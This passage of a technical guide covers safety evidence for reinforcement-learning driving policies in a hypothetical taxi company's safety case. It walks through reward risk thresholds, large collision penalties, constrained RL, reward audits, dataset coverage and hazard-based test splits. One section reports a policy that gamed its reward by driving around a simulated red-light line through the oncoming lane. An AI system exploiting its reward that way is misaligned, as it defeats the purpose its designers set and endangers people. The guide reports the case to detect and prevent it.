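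| Run-time limits | Other components catch unsafe actions and departures from the domain without creating new dangers | The safety layer brakes so sharply that following cars run into the vehicle |

The leaves of the tree differ in importance, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. A low failure rate in simulation is weak evidence if the simulator models braking incorrectly or contains no cyclists. Internal evidence is the least essential of the six. It can suggest that a good score depends on a shortcut, but no finding about a network's activations could replace a measured collision rate. Unlike the others, the run-time leaf can still protect people when the company is wrong about another leaf, but only from dangers that the safety layer can detect.

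A leaf can also fail because of its wording. If the company's requirement is only "does not run red lights", the reward and the test may define a violation differently, as the training simulator and CARLA did for Sisask and colleagues. The same policy will then look lawful under one definition and reckless under the other. The requirement should state where the vehicle is and what the signal shows when a violation begins.

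When a leaf fails, the company can retrain the policy or narrow the claim. Suppose the policy performs poorly at roundabouts, as Cornelisse and colleagues' did. Training on more roundabouts might fix the problem, but it would create release 1.1, and the company would have to check that the new network still handles everything the old one did. The company could instead narrow the claim by removing the city's roundabouts from the operational design domain. This would leave the network unchanged, but the taxis would need longer routes and a reliable way to avoid the excluded roads, and the company would have to recompute the failure rate for the remaining streets.

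## Writing safety into the reward and checking what the policy learned

The first leaf of the taxi company's claim tree is that high-reward driving also meets the safety requirements. PPO moves the network towards whatever earns the most reward, so if the reward trades safety for speed at a bad rate, better training makes the policy repeat that trade more reliably. Designers often don't choose this rate themselves. It is set by the collision penalty, the value of the goal and the discount, and can be calculated from these three numbers.

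### How much risk a reward accepts

In their 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues train policies on WOMD scenes with about the simplest reward possible: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 for everything else. Suppose a car with this reward is waiting to cross a busy road. If it goes now, it reaches its goal in 80 steps of a tenth of a second, but with probability $p$ a collision ends the trip at step 40. If it waits for a larger gap, it arrives safely in 110 steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step and a collision penalty of $M$, the two choices are worth

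$$V_{\text{go}} = (1-p)\,0.99^{80} - p\,M\,0.99^{40} \approx 0.448\,(1-p) - 0.669\,pM, \qquad V_{\text{wait}} = 0.99^{110} \approx 0.331$$

With $M = 1$, going is worth more than waiting whenever $p$ is below about 10%. Maximising the reward therefore means choosing a manoeuvre that saves three seconds even if it leads to a crash almost one time in ten.

Without the discount, both trips would be worth 1 and no risk would be worth taking. With a discount of 0.999, the threshold drops to 1.4%. The threshold also depends on the length of a step. Doubling the control rate to 20 steps a second, without changing the reward or the discount, would raise it to 14%.

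The threshold is the highest risk worth taking under the reward. The actual collision rate can be far lower, because in most scenes the policy can reach its goal without taking any risk. But the impatience does appear in the driving. Cornelisse and colleagues' plain self-play policy finished its scenes in 38 steps on average, while a version that they also held close to human driving data took 64. They attribute the rush to discounting and point out that a person wants to arrive on time, not as soon as possible.

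Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied a similar test to published rewards. They compared a trip that crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a trip that succeeds, and calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally under each reward. They left out discounting, so by their method driving scores higher under the +1/−1 reward once more than half of all trips succeed. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven wrongly scored the crash above staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

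### Why a bigger penalty is hard to learn from

The obvious fix is to raise $M$. Suppose the company wants the car to refuse any gamble of this kind with a risk above one in a million. A car that took one such gamble per kilometre, always at the threshold, would then crash about once in a million kilometres, which is close to the American figure of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. Setting the two values equal and solving for the penalty gives

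$$M = \frac{0.448\,(1-p) - 0.331}{0.669\,p} \approx 174{,}000 \quad \text{for } p = 10^{-6}$$

Although a penalty of this size is correct in theory, it is nearly useless in training, mainly because the collisions that matter are so rare. A buffer of 524,288 steps holds about 6,500 attempts at an 80-step crossing, so a collision that happens once in a million attempts appears in about one buffer in 150. In all the others, going looks risk-free, so the update makes the policy more likely to go. When a crash does appear, it has an enormous negative advantage.

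The critic normally learns by reducing its squared error. One unforeseen crash adds about 30 billion to that error, while an unforeseen success adds at most 1. Yet the critic has to be accurate to about 0.1 to choose correctly between going and waiting. Crashes also affect the policy, because the size of each step's gradient grows with its advantage. PPO's clipping limits how far the action probabilities move, but not the size of the advantage. Many programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, but then one crash shrinks the signal from all the ordinary driving to almost nothing. Where the policy and the critic share weights, large updates to the critic also disturb the driving. Dividing every reward by 174,000 doesn't solve the problem, because reaching the goal is then worth only six millionths.

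A heavy collision penalty also does harm early in training, when the policy crashes constantly and its best option is to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This should get the car moving, but the final weight is just as large and the collisions are rarer. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe how Gigaflow's training concentrates on informative events by discarding up to 80% of steps, those whose results the critic had predicted well. This makes better use of the rare crashes in the buffer but doesn't add new ones.

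### More terms, and weights that can change

Another approach is to penalise danger before it becomes a collision, so that the policy gets frequent small signals instead of a rare huge one. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) start with the example of a car blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the reward function penalises every moment of delay, the total eventually exceeds the collision penalty, and the car gets a higher reward by driving into the obstacle than by waiting. With a delay penalty of 0.01 per step and a collision penalty of 1, this takes ten seconds.

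Abouelazm and colleagues rank the terms of their reward, with collisions and other events that end a trip at the top, then traffic rules, then progress and risk, then driving style and comfort. The risk term grows as the car moves further inside a safe clearance from another road user. They calculate this clearance by assuming, for example, that the car in front brakes as hard as it can while their own car is still accelerating. They trained agents in CARLA to cross junctions without signals, using DQN, an older algorithm that learns a value for each available action. The risk term cut the share of trips ending in a collision from 35.5% to 19.6% in moderate traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the densest traffic. (The "21%" reduction in the paper's abstract is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 40%.) However, departures from the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3% in moderate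 traffic and from none to 12.8% in dense traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, but a car that leaves the road to keep its distance may be hitting something else that the reward counts differently.

Extra reward terms are risky because they usually describe how to drive rather than what should result. Knox and colleagues found such terms in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. A hint is safe if it adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from situation $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any score for a situation. These additions leave the best policies unchanged because they cancel along the trip apart from a fixed starting amount. They can therefore speed up learning but cannot repair a bad risk threshold. Adding more terms does not automatically make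 a policy robust either. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, policies kept colliding with IDM traffic whether they were trained on a reward covering goals, collisions and road departures or on one that added comfort and lane-keeping.

Gigaflow's network receives its randomly drawn reward weights as inputs, so engineers can change the driving style after training. Lowering the red-light weight, for instance, makes the policy more likely to run red lights. Researchers disagree about how much design effort this saves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the effort shifts to choosing the distribution the weights are drawn from.

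Adjustable reward weights are convenient, but for a safety case they are part of the release, since a wrong value in a configuration file could make a cautious car reckless without any change to the network. Their useful range is also limited to the values used in training. The policies in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* were trained with a basic collision weight between 0 and 3, plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second, and they drive with the weight at 3, the top of that range. At 10 metres per second the penalty is therefore 4, which would lower the acceptable risk in the crossing example only to 3.7%.

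### Constraints and predicted violations

Constrained reinforcement learning takes safety out of the reward and gives it a separate limit. The designer defines a cost, for example 1 for each collision, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J^R$ whose expected cost $J^C$ stays within a limit $\kappa$. The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian form:

$$\min_{\mu \ge 0}\ \max_{\theta}\ \ J^R(\pi_\theta) - \mu\,\big(J^C(\pi_\theta) - \kappa\big)$$

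The multiplier $\mu$ acts as an adjustable collision penalty. After each round of driving, the program raises $\mu$ if the measured cost exceeded the limit and lowers it if the cost was under the limit. It never lowers $\mu$ below zero. PPO then improves the policy using the current $\mu$. The designer can therefore set a tolerable collision rate instead of guessing the penalty that would produce it, and an assessor can compare that rate with the safety requirement.

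To make the car in the crossing example avoid a one-in-a-million risk, $\mu$ would still have to rise to about 174,000, and the program would need millions of trips to measure whether the cost was above the limit. The limit also applies to an average, so a policy could meet it while taking serious risks in one uncommon kind of scene.

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested whether constrained algorithms do better with a forecast of safety violations. It used SRPL (Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning), a method developed earlier by Mani and colleagues, and examined whether its success in controlled benchmark environments extends to recorded traffic. SRPL trains a second network to estimate how many steps remain before the next violation. The program labels past driving by counting back up to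 60 steps from each collision or road departure, and the second network learns to predict a probability for each interval. The policy receives these probabilities along with its normal observations.

One study trained PPO-Lagrangian and four other constrained algorithms on 5,000 scenes from WOMD and another 5,000 from nuPlan, then tested each on 1,000 new scenes from the same dataset. Each collision or departure from the road added 2 to the cost.

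| Algorithm, without → with SRPL | WOMD: average cost | WOMD: reached destination | nuPlan: average cost | nuPlan: reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
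| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

The forecasts helped most algorithms on WOMD, but on nuPlan they more than doubled the cost for two of the five. The forecasts also seemed to steady the driving under random noise in the simulated lidar. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to over 10 at fairly low noise levels, while the cost with forecasts stayed below 3.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya go too far when they recommend PPO-Lagrangian with SRPL for safety-critical deployments on the grounds that its cost fell in every comparison. When they trained it on WOMD and tested it on nuPlan, SRPL's forecasts cut the cost from 2.85 to 1.61 but also cut the share of destinations reached from 65% to 49%, so some of the safety gain came from completing fewer trips. Replaying the recorded WOMD trips gave a cost of 0.16, about a tenth of the best PPO-Lagrangian result. Training lasted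 only 3.84 million steps, so the method might do much better at the scale of modern self-play, but these results don't show that it would.

The effect sizes of up to 0.86 are also doubtful, because under the paper's formula a rise from 81% to 90% over 1,000 paired scenes cannot give more than about 0.3. The calculation probably left out the scenes whose outcome stayed the same.

### What the Tartu policies learned

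All these remedies depend on the cost or the reward measuring the right thing. The study by Sisask and colleagues in Tartu is valuable because the team checked whether it did for each rule, and published what they found when it did not.

The policies trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode put 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square, along with parked cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths. The reward gave 0.25 for each waypoint reached and small amounts for keeping to the lane and moving. It penalised collisions, touching the road edge, crossing a stop line at a red light and harsh acceleration. As in Gigaflow, most of the reward weights were randomised and given to the policy as inputs. The two networks, a simple one and a transformer, each trained for eight to ten days on one graphics card. In that time the simple network gathered 630 years of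 driving and the slower transformer gathered 57. Gigaflow gathered about 9,500 years. The simulator also varied tyre grip and the strength of the steering and pedals without giving the policy the values. Policies trained without the steering and pedal variation made no useful progress in CARLA.

On two other sets of CARLA routes, the better of the two models also scored low, with 27 and 23 out of 100 against Gigaflow's 99 and 92. In Waymax, the simple network collided in 4.3% of scenes and the transformer in 2.2%, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Many of the CARLA failures involved no crash. The policies left the planned route in 45% of runs, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint, and got stuck in 17%, sometimes nose to nose with an oncoming car that also did not yield.

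The team watched 110 of the transformer's red-light violations. Most occurred because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently, but in 16% the policy had found a loophole. The training simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises only vehicles that touch the line. The policy pulled into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and crossed the junction on red. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a good score by meeting the reward's definition while defeating its purpose. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the learner is to blame for correctly optimising a faulty reward.

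The reward penalized driving the wrong way, but too weakly. With the weights that the team gave the policy in these tests, the penalty for touching the red line was 1. The penalty for facing against the lane was 0.025 per step, which added up to less than 0.4 for a second and a half on the wrong side. Whether the detour also earned more reward than waiting for green would depend on the discount and how long the light stayed red. Gigaflow ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe it modelled them in much the same way.

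The reward had no term for stop lines. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the team treated every line as a yield line and left the policy to learn yielding from the threat of a collision. To test whether it had, they built 63 scenes in which a vehicle on a main road and another behind a stop line on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. No vehicles collided, but in 59% of the scenes the main-road vehicle gave way to the one that should have waited. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, yielding changed in only one scene, where the side-road vehicle began to give way once its line was hidden. The policy had apparently not learned to yield at stop lines, and a collision count alone would not have revealed this.

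The same gap appeared in CARLA, where the team watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, there was nobody to yield to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk in 64 test scenes. When the same pedestrians walked across, it stopped for 14%, drove across in front of 15% and passed behind the other 71%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%. But passing behind might endanger a pedestrian who hesitates or turns back, and the training pedestrians never did either. The policy also gets no label distinguishing pedestrians from other small objects, because the perception system on the team's real car does not provide one.

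Some good driving behavior appeared without a specific rule. In 128 scenes that began in the wrong lane for a turn, the transformer moved to the correct lane in all but one. Turning from the wrong lane tends to lead to conflicts with other vehicles, so a policy may learn to change lanes just by avoiding those conflicts. Giving way at a stop line, however, often delays the driver and gains nothing if the other car will brake.

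The adjustable weights had only some of the intended effect. Vehicles with a very low road-edge weight left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25, on a scale that ran to 1, made no further difference.

### How to audit a reward

The Tartu failures suggest a procedure that the taxi company could follow. It starts by listing every traffic rule that applies in the operational design domain and writing beside each one the reward term that enforces it, with the exact condition that triggers the term. Rules with no term go on the list too, since these are the ones the policy will follow only when it happens to pay. Applied to the Tartu reward, the first few lines would look like this:

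| Rule | Term in the reward | What the term measures | Paired scenes to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a red light | Penalty of up to 1 | Contact with the red line across the vehicle's own lane | The same red light with the oncoming lane open, then blocked |
| Give way at a stop line | None | Nothing, unless the vehicles collide | The same two vehicles with the line on one road, then on the other |
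| Give way at a crosswalk | None | Nothing about giving way | The same waiting pedestrian with the crosswalk marked, then unmarked |
| Keep to the speed limit | None | Nothing | The same empty road with a limit of 30 km/h, then 50 |

The last line can be checked without simulation. Sisask and colleagues list no speed limit among the policy's observations, so the network cannot adapt to one.

Next, the auditor compares the total reward for each violation with the total for the nearest lawful alternative, as Knox and colleagues recommend for suspected loopholes. If the violation has the higher total, the reward is at fault and more training will make things worse. If it has the lower total but the policy does it anyway, the problem is more likely to be in the training. This calculation requires the reward, the discount, the step length and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the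 ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely reported all of these.

The network is then tested on paired scenes that differ in one respect, chosen so that the rule and the reward's proxy for it require different behaviour. If the policy waits at the red light only when the oncoming lane is blocked, it has learned to respond to the line rather than the light. If its driving stays the same when the stop line moves to the other road, the line probably doesn't affect its decision. The stop-line result shows why the auditor should record who yielded as well as whether anyone crashed.

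Finally, people have to watch the violations. A random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given cause of 3% or more of them. But the violation detector must be independent of the reward. The Tartu simulator did not count driving round the red line as an offence, so a search of the training records for red-light penalties would have found nothing. The team discovered the trick because CARLA defined the offence differently. An auditor without a second simulator can write a separate check from the traffic code, such as whether any part of the car entered the junction while its signal was red. The auditor can also watch a sample of runs with no recorded violations.

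Closing a loophole usually means changing the reward. Sisask and colleagues propose extra penalties for driving through a junction on red, whichever lane the car came from, and for passing a waiting pedestrian. They have not found a general way to compute whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line, and suggest using human driving data for rules like this. The company might also have the run-time safety layer enforce a simple rule.

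After each change to the reward, the policy must be retrained and the whole audit repeated, because a penalty that stops one trick may make another worthwhile. Repeated fixes can also overfit the reward to the audit scenes. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error, adjusting them until the policy looked right in the scenes they were watching. As in AMLAS-RL, a separate team should therefore keep some of the paired scenes hidden from the designers and use them only to test a policy that the designers believe is finished.

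## Measuring which dangerous situations the recordings contain

A reward, however well designed, can only shape driving in situations that occur in training. The second leaf of the taxi company's claim tree is therefore that training covers the dangerous situations on its streets. The size of a dataset is a poor measure of this coverage. Waymo lists 574 hours of driving and 10.8 million tracked objects in WOMD, but most of the data shows normal driving.

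### Why the logs contain so little danger

A rough calculation suggests that WOMD contains few crashes. *GPUDrive* reports that sampled WOMD scenes had an average of about 11 road users that had to move more than two metres to reach their goals. Eleven vehicles driving at 30 km/h for the dataset's 574 hours would cover about 190,000 km. Over that distance, there would be 0.2 crashes at the average American rate of police-reported crashes, or about eight at San Francisco's much higher crash rate. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) also observe that the recorded human trajectories rarely or never include a collision or a departure from the road.

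Waymo chose the WOMD segments by searching its recordings for interesting behaviour such as unprotected turns, merges and lane changes. *Symphony* (2022) contrasts these segments, which were chosen for interactions between pairs of road users, with a Waymo in-house dataset of 1.1 million segments that was not selected in this way. Because of the selection, interactions are more common in WOMD than in ordinary driving, and the share of merges is not the share a taxi would meet. Most interactions are harmless, however, and a search for pairs of interacting vehicles would not target debris in the road.

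*Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared WOMD with separate recordings of everyday robotaxi driving in Phoenix and found that WOMD underrepresents short headways and abrupt decelerations, both of which matter in a safety assessment. The Phoenix data came from one urban corridor in early 2023, so some of the difference may be due to the place and date.

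The nine-second window also cuts off events that take longer to unfold. A car at 50 km/h covers 125 metres in that time, which is enough for a junction but too short for a cyclist weaving along a whole street or an ambulance approaching from far behind. A window may also begin too late to show an early warning, such as a ball rolling into the road ahead of a child. Developers can recover some of this missing footage from Waymo's 20-second version. *ScenarioNet* (2023), a platform that converts several datasets to one format, uses that version for its Waymo scenes.

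WOMD comes from six American cities: San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle. A company working elsewhere could train on a map of its own city, as Sisask and colleagues did in Tartu. Drivers at some small residential junctions there must give way to traffic from the right, and the largest junctions have up to 16 incoming lanes. However, a local map does not record how local people drive. Waymo warns against using its dataset to evaluate the real-life performance of any vehicle.

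### What the simulators leave out

Converting logs for a simulator removes more situations. *Nocturne* (2022), which describes an early simulator for WOMD scenes, reports that its developers dropped every scene with traffic lights because the recording car often saw too few signals to determine the state of the whole junction. The remaining scenes were mostly roundabouts, unsignalled junctions, arterial roads and parking lots. The developers also kept only the vehicles visible at the start of a scene, so that none would suddenly appear in front of another. This avoids unfair collisions but also removes realistic hazards, such as a car emerging from behind a parked lorry.

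In a flat simulator, a car on an overpass appears to hit the car beneath it. ScenarioNet therefore excludes scenes with large changes in height. This filter probably also removes steep hills and the crests that hide oncoming traffic.

In GPUDrive, about 2% of goals are unreachable because the dataset labels some passable points, such as a parking-lot exit, as solid road edges. The simulator makes vehicles with these goals repeat their recorded paths, so the policy gets less practice at pulling out of parking lots.

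Some of these gaps have closed, but a developer has to check the simulator's settings as well as its name. Cornelisse and colleagues left out pedestrians and cyclists in 2025 but included them in their 2026 study. The documentation for version 2.0 of *PufferDrive*, the simulator maintained by New York University's Emerge Lab, still lists no traffic-light state among the policy's observations. If a developer includes a junction with traffic lights but the policy can't observe their state, the policy is training at a different kind of junction. By default, the simulator also freezes any road user that the policy does not control, so in vehicle-only mode a pedestrian who crossed the road in the log stands still.

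Several teams have added signals, including Sisask and colleagues on their Tartu map. *Pictura* (2026) describes a simulator with working lights on the synthetic maps from CARLA. Neither restores the WOMD scenes with signals. Version 1.3.0 or later of the dataset is better for restoring them, because Waymo improved the timing of the traffic-light records in October 2024.

A benchmark can also hide a gap in how a policy handles traffic lights. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that giving a policy the state of the lights raised its score in all six nuPlan tests, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Adding a penalty for red-light violations cut the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03% but lowered all six scores. nuPlan does not count red-light violations in its score, so a developer choosing by score would have picked the policy that ran more red lights.

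Random sampling can remove rare scenes even when no filter is applied. Cornelisse and colleagues' 2026 study used at most 50,000 of about 500,000 training scenes, drawn at random. If a hazard appears in only ten of the 500,000 scenes, a random tenth has a 35% chance of including none of them. The ready-made training download in Emerge Lab's *Data* has 10,000 scenes, and a random sample of that size would have about an 80% chance of including none. The company should therefore count the scenes in each hazard category before and after every conversion step.

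### Categories and combinations

The categories for that count should come from the operational design domain. For each type of road in the domain, the company lists the manoeuvres its taxis will make there and the road users who could conflict with them. Crash records help to add situations the engineers missed. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues), Nvidia's guide to its own safety tools, recommends searching national crash databases and the research literature for rare scenarios.

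Each category then needs a rule that a program can apply to the tracks. "Left turn across traffic" might mean that the ego vehicle turns left by at least 60 degrees and crosses the path of an oncoming vehicle that reaches the same point within four seconds. Such rules can count only situations that somebody thought of and that the log records. For example, no rule can find distracted pedestrians if the log records each pedestrian only as a moving box.

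A category can also contain many examples but few difficult ones. Cornelisse and colleagues searched about 129,000 training scenes for their 2025 study and found that 0.73% of 4.2 million vehicles made a U-turn and 1.13% drove in reverse. Most of the roughly 47,000 reversing vehicles were backing out of a parking space, and the researchers found a distinct lack of goals that required a complex U-turn.

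Danger often comes from a combination of ordinary conditions, so the next check is which combinations occur. Suppose the company describes each scene by six road layouts, five manoeuvres, four types of other road user, three levels of traffic and three kinds of weather. That gives 1,080 combinations, and there are too few rare events to cover them all. A common compromise is to require every pair of values to appear at least once, which reduces the target to 173 pairs. Pairwise coverage can still miss a hazard that needs three conditions at once. For example, the scenes might include cyclists at right turns, cyclists in rain and right turns in rain, but no cyclist beside a right-turning car in the rain.

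WOMD's tracks have no field for weather, so the company would have to get weather data from another source. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, added ice by simulation. They recorded eight hours of driving in BeamNG.tech, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics, and half of it included changes between asphalt and ice. They then trained a network to predict how the car would move and used it in GPUDrive to train a policy that follows paths from WOMD. This exposes the policy to skidding, but the drivers whose paths it follows were presumably not on ice.

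### Near misses and time to collision

Since crashes are almost absent, assessors look for near misses using *surrogate measures*, numbers that indicate how close a situation came to a collision. The most common is time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car following another in the same lane, it is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}}} \qquad \text{when } v_{\text{ego}} > v_{\text{lead}},$$

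where $d$ is the gap between the bumpers and $v_{\text{ego}}$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead. A car at 14 m/s that is 20 metres behind a car at 4 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. The company can compute the lowest value in every scene and count how many scenes in each category fall below, say, 1.5 seconds.

Time to collision misses danger when both vehicles are travelling at the same speed. Two cars at 50 km/h with five metres between them have no finite time to collision, because the gap is not closing. But if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, they collide a third of a second after the follower starts braking. At junctions, calculating time to collision requires the full paths of both vehicles, so many analysts instead use *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving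 a patch of road and another arriving there.

Neither measure finds a pedestrian hidden behind a van, because that person has no track until the recording car detects them. False alarms also occur, such as a low value for a car ahead that is about to turn off the road. A person should therefore watch a sample of both flagged and unflagged scenes.

### Distance between scenes

A neural network can compare scenes without a list of categories by turning each scene into a set of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. The company can record a few weeks of driving in its own city, embed those scenes, and measure the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the training set. Scenes with no close neighbour suggest a gap in the training set. Topan and colleagues recommend this kind of search because it finds logs of similar driving situations even when their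 labels differ.

How well the distances capture danger depends on the network's inputs and training. If the embedding comes from a policy that does not receive the state of traffic lights, two scenes that differ only in whether the light is red or green are at distance zero. A network trained to recognise road layouts might place a scene with a child at the kerb very close to the same scene without the child, while treating an oddly shaped but harmless junction as very unusual. The company can test for this by adding or removing one hazard at a time and checking that the distance changes more than it does for harmless edits.

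### Estimating what the sample has missed

All these methods describe scenes that the company has. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses them to estimate how much is missing. If a sample has $N$ scenes and $N_1$ of them are the only member of their category, then

$$\text{share of further scenes in unseen categories} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

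If the company samples 10,000 scenes and 150 are the only member of their category, about 1.5% of further scenes should fall in categories that it has not yet seen. This estimate comes from removing each scene in turn and checking whether the other 9,999 include its category. The category is missing only for the 150 scenes that were the sole members of theirs, which are 1.5% of the sample. The next new scene is in much the same position as a removed one, so its category should be missing about as often.

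A taxi that drives eight hours a day goes through 3,200 nine-second scenes. If 1.5% of them belong to unseen categories, it would meet about 48 such scenes every day. Most would probably be harmless, because the estimate includes all unseen categories, not only dangerous ones.

The answer depends heavily on how finely the company draws its categories, as these invented figures for the same 10,000 scenes show.

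| How the company defines a category | Categories found | Categories with one scene | Estimated unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road layout only | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Layout, manoeuvre and type of other road user | 900 | 150 | 1.5% |
| The same, plus speed and distance in small steps | 6,500 | 5,200 | 52% |

None of these answers is wrong, but a developer who wants a low number can get one by merging categories. The developer should therefore settle on the categories before counting, and put two situations in different categories only if a competent driver would handle them differently. It should also publish the estimates it gets with coarser and finer categories.

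The estimate also assumes that scenes are independent random draws from the driving that the taxis will do. WOMD scenes are not, because Waymo selected the segments for interactions and the nine-second windows overlap. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) reports about 576,000 windows across the training, validation and test sets, which is more than five for each 20-second segment. If one unusual event appears in three windows, its category has three members and no longer counts towards $N_1$, so the estimate is too low. Counting each segment once fixes the overlap. The selection bias is harder to remove, and the best remedy is to compute the estimate from the company's own recordings of the streets where its taxis will drive.

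Rare dangers can exist even when the estimate is zero. A situation that occurs in one scene in 100,000 will probably be missing from a sample of 10,000 scenes, yet a single taxi would encounter it about once a month.

### Training more often on difficult scenes

Most developers draw training scenes uniformly at random, so the policy spends most of its time on scenes it can already handle. *Curriculum learning* instead favours scenes the policy can still learn from. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* tested several ways of choosing these scenes in GPUDrive. With 1,000 training scenes, the curricula brought the policy to a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than random sampling did and cut training time by 77%. With 80,000 scenes, the best curriculum needed 72% fewer steps, although favouring crowded scenes worked equally well.

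These are gains in speed, and the study does not break down the results by type of hazard. The test was also easy, because the vehicles had little time to hit anything. Waymo does not release the later part of its test scenes, so the public recordings last just over one second, and the goals at the end of them were only about a second's drive away.

The program's scoring rule determines which hazards it prioritises. One score in the study is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of vehicles in the scene that reach their goals, so it is highest when half of them succeed. If one of two vehicles fails, the score is 0.25, but if one of twenty fails, it is less than 0.05, so the curriculum shifts towards scenes with few vehicles. A scene in which every vehicle fails scores zero, the same as one in which every vehicle succeeds, so the most dangerous scenes could get the lowest priority. Episodes also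 continue after a collision, so a vehicle that crashes and then reaches its goal counts as a success. The researchers also tried a stricter version that counts only clean arrivals.

In 150 test scenes, the policy trained by random sampling scored 0.90 for matching how often recorded vehicles leave the road, while three of the curriculum policies scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Human drivers rarely leave the road, so these three policies probably did so more often, which is another reason for caution.

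*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes other methods, which add more hostile scenes as training goes on, or choose scenes by past rewards or by how badly the critic predicted the outcome. All of these methods can increase practice with a rare hazard only if the scene collection includes it. The company should measure the failure rate in each hazard category before and after adopting a curriculum, since the average could improve while one category gets worse.

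### Why a random test set is not enough

The usual test is a large random sample of unseen scenes. *Comfort by Construction* (2026), for example, trains on 80,000 WOMD scenes and tests on 10,000. This shows whether the policy has memorised its training scenes, but the test scenes come from the same cities and selection process, so they have the same gaps. Rare failures also have little effect on the average. If 1% of the test scenes are roundabouts and the policy fails in half of them, it can still succeed in 99.5% of all scenes.

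A tougher test keeps a whole kind of driving out of training. To split by city, the company trains on five cities, tests on the sixth, and repeats this for each city. It should put all scenes with overlapping maps on the same side of the split, or the policy may be tested on a junction from its training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* goes further by training on WOMD and testing on nuPlan and Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. A drop in performance across datasets is harder to interpret, because the sensors and labelling methods change along with the roads.

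For a split by road type, the company removes every roundabout from training and tests on roundabouts alone. For a split by hazard, it might hold out every scene in which a cyclist crosses the path of a turning car. These tests show how the policy performs on a category it wasn't trained on, which is the best available evidence about situations that nobody thought to list. Before release, the company can train a final version on all the categories, but it then needs fresh scenes from each category to test that version.

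Some test sets already concentrate on difficult driving. DriveZero's developers report that one policy with traffic-light input had a nuPlan score of 95.2 on randomly chosen scenes and 88.4 on a "hard" set. The Interactive1k set from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* focuses on interactions between vehicles. Waymo has also released 5,000 segments for end-to-end driving, which according to Gu and colleagues include construction zones, cut-ins, and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. For these segments, Waymo lists camera images, routing instructions and the recording car's own path, but not the tracks of other road users, which a PPO simulator would need to rebuild the scenes.

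A test set full of hazards cannot give an overall failure rate directly because, as Topan and colleagues point out, a statistical claim requires data that match the driving customers will do. The company can correct for the difference by measuring the failure rate in each category and weighting it by how often its taxis will meet that category. Suppose pedestrians cross in 2% of the test scenes but in 10% of the scenes on the company's streets, and the policy fails in 1% of scenes with crossing pedestrians and 0.1% of all others. The failure rate is then 0.12% on the test set and 0.19% on the streets. Weighting cannot correct for a category with no test scenes, so the company has to record such scenes, generate them in simulation, or keep its taxis off the streets where they occur.

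## Checking the simulator against recorded and real driving

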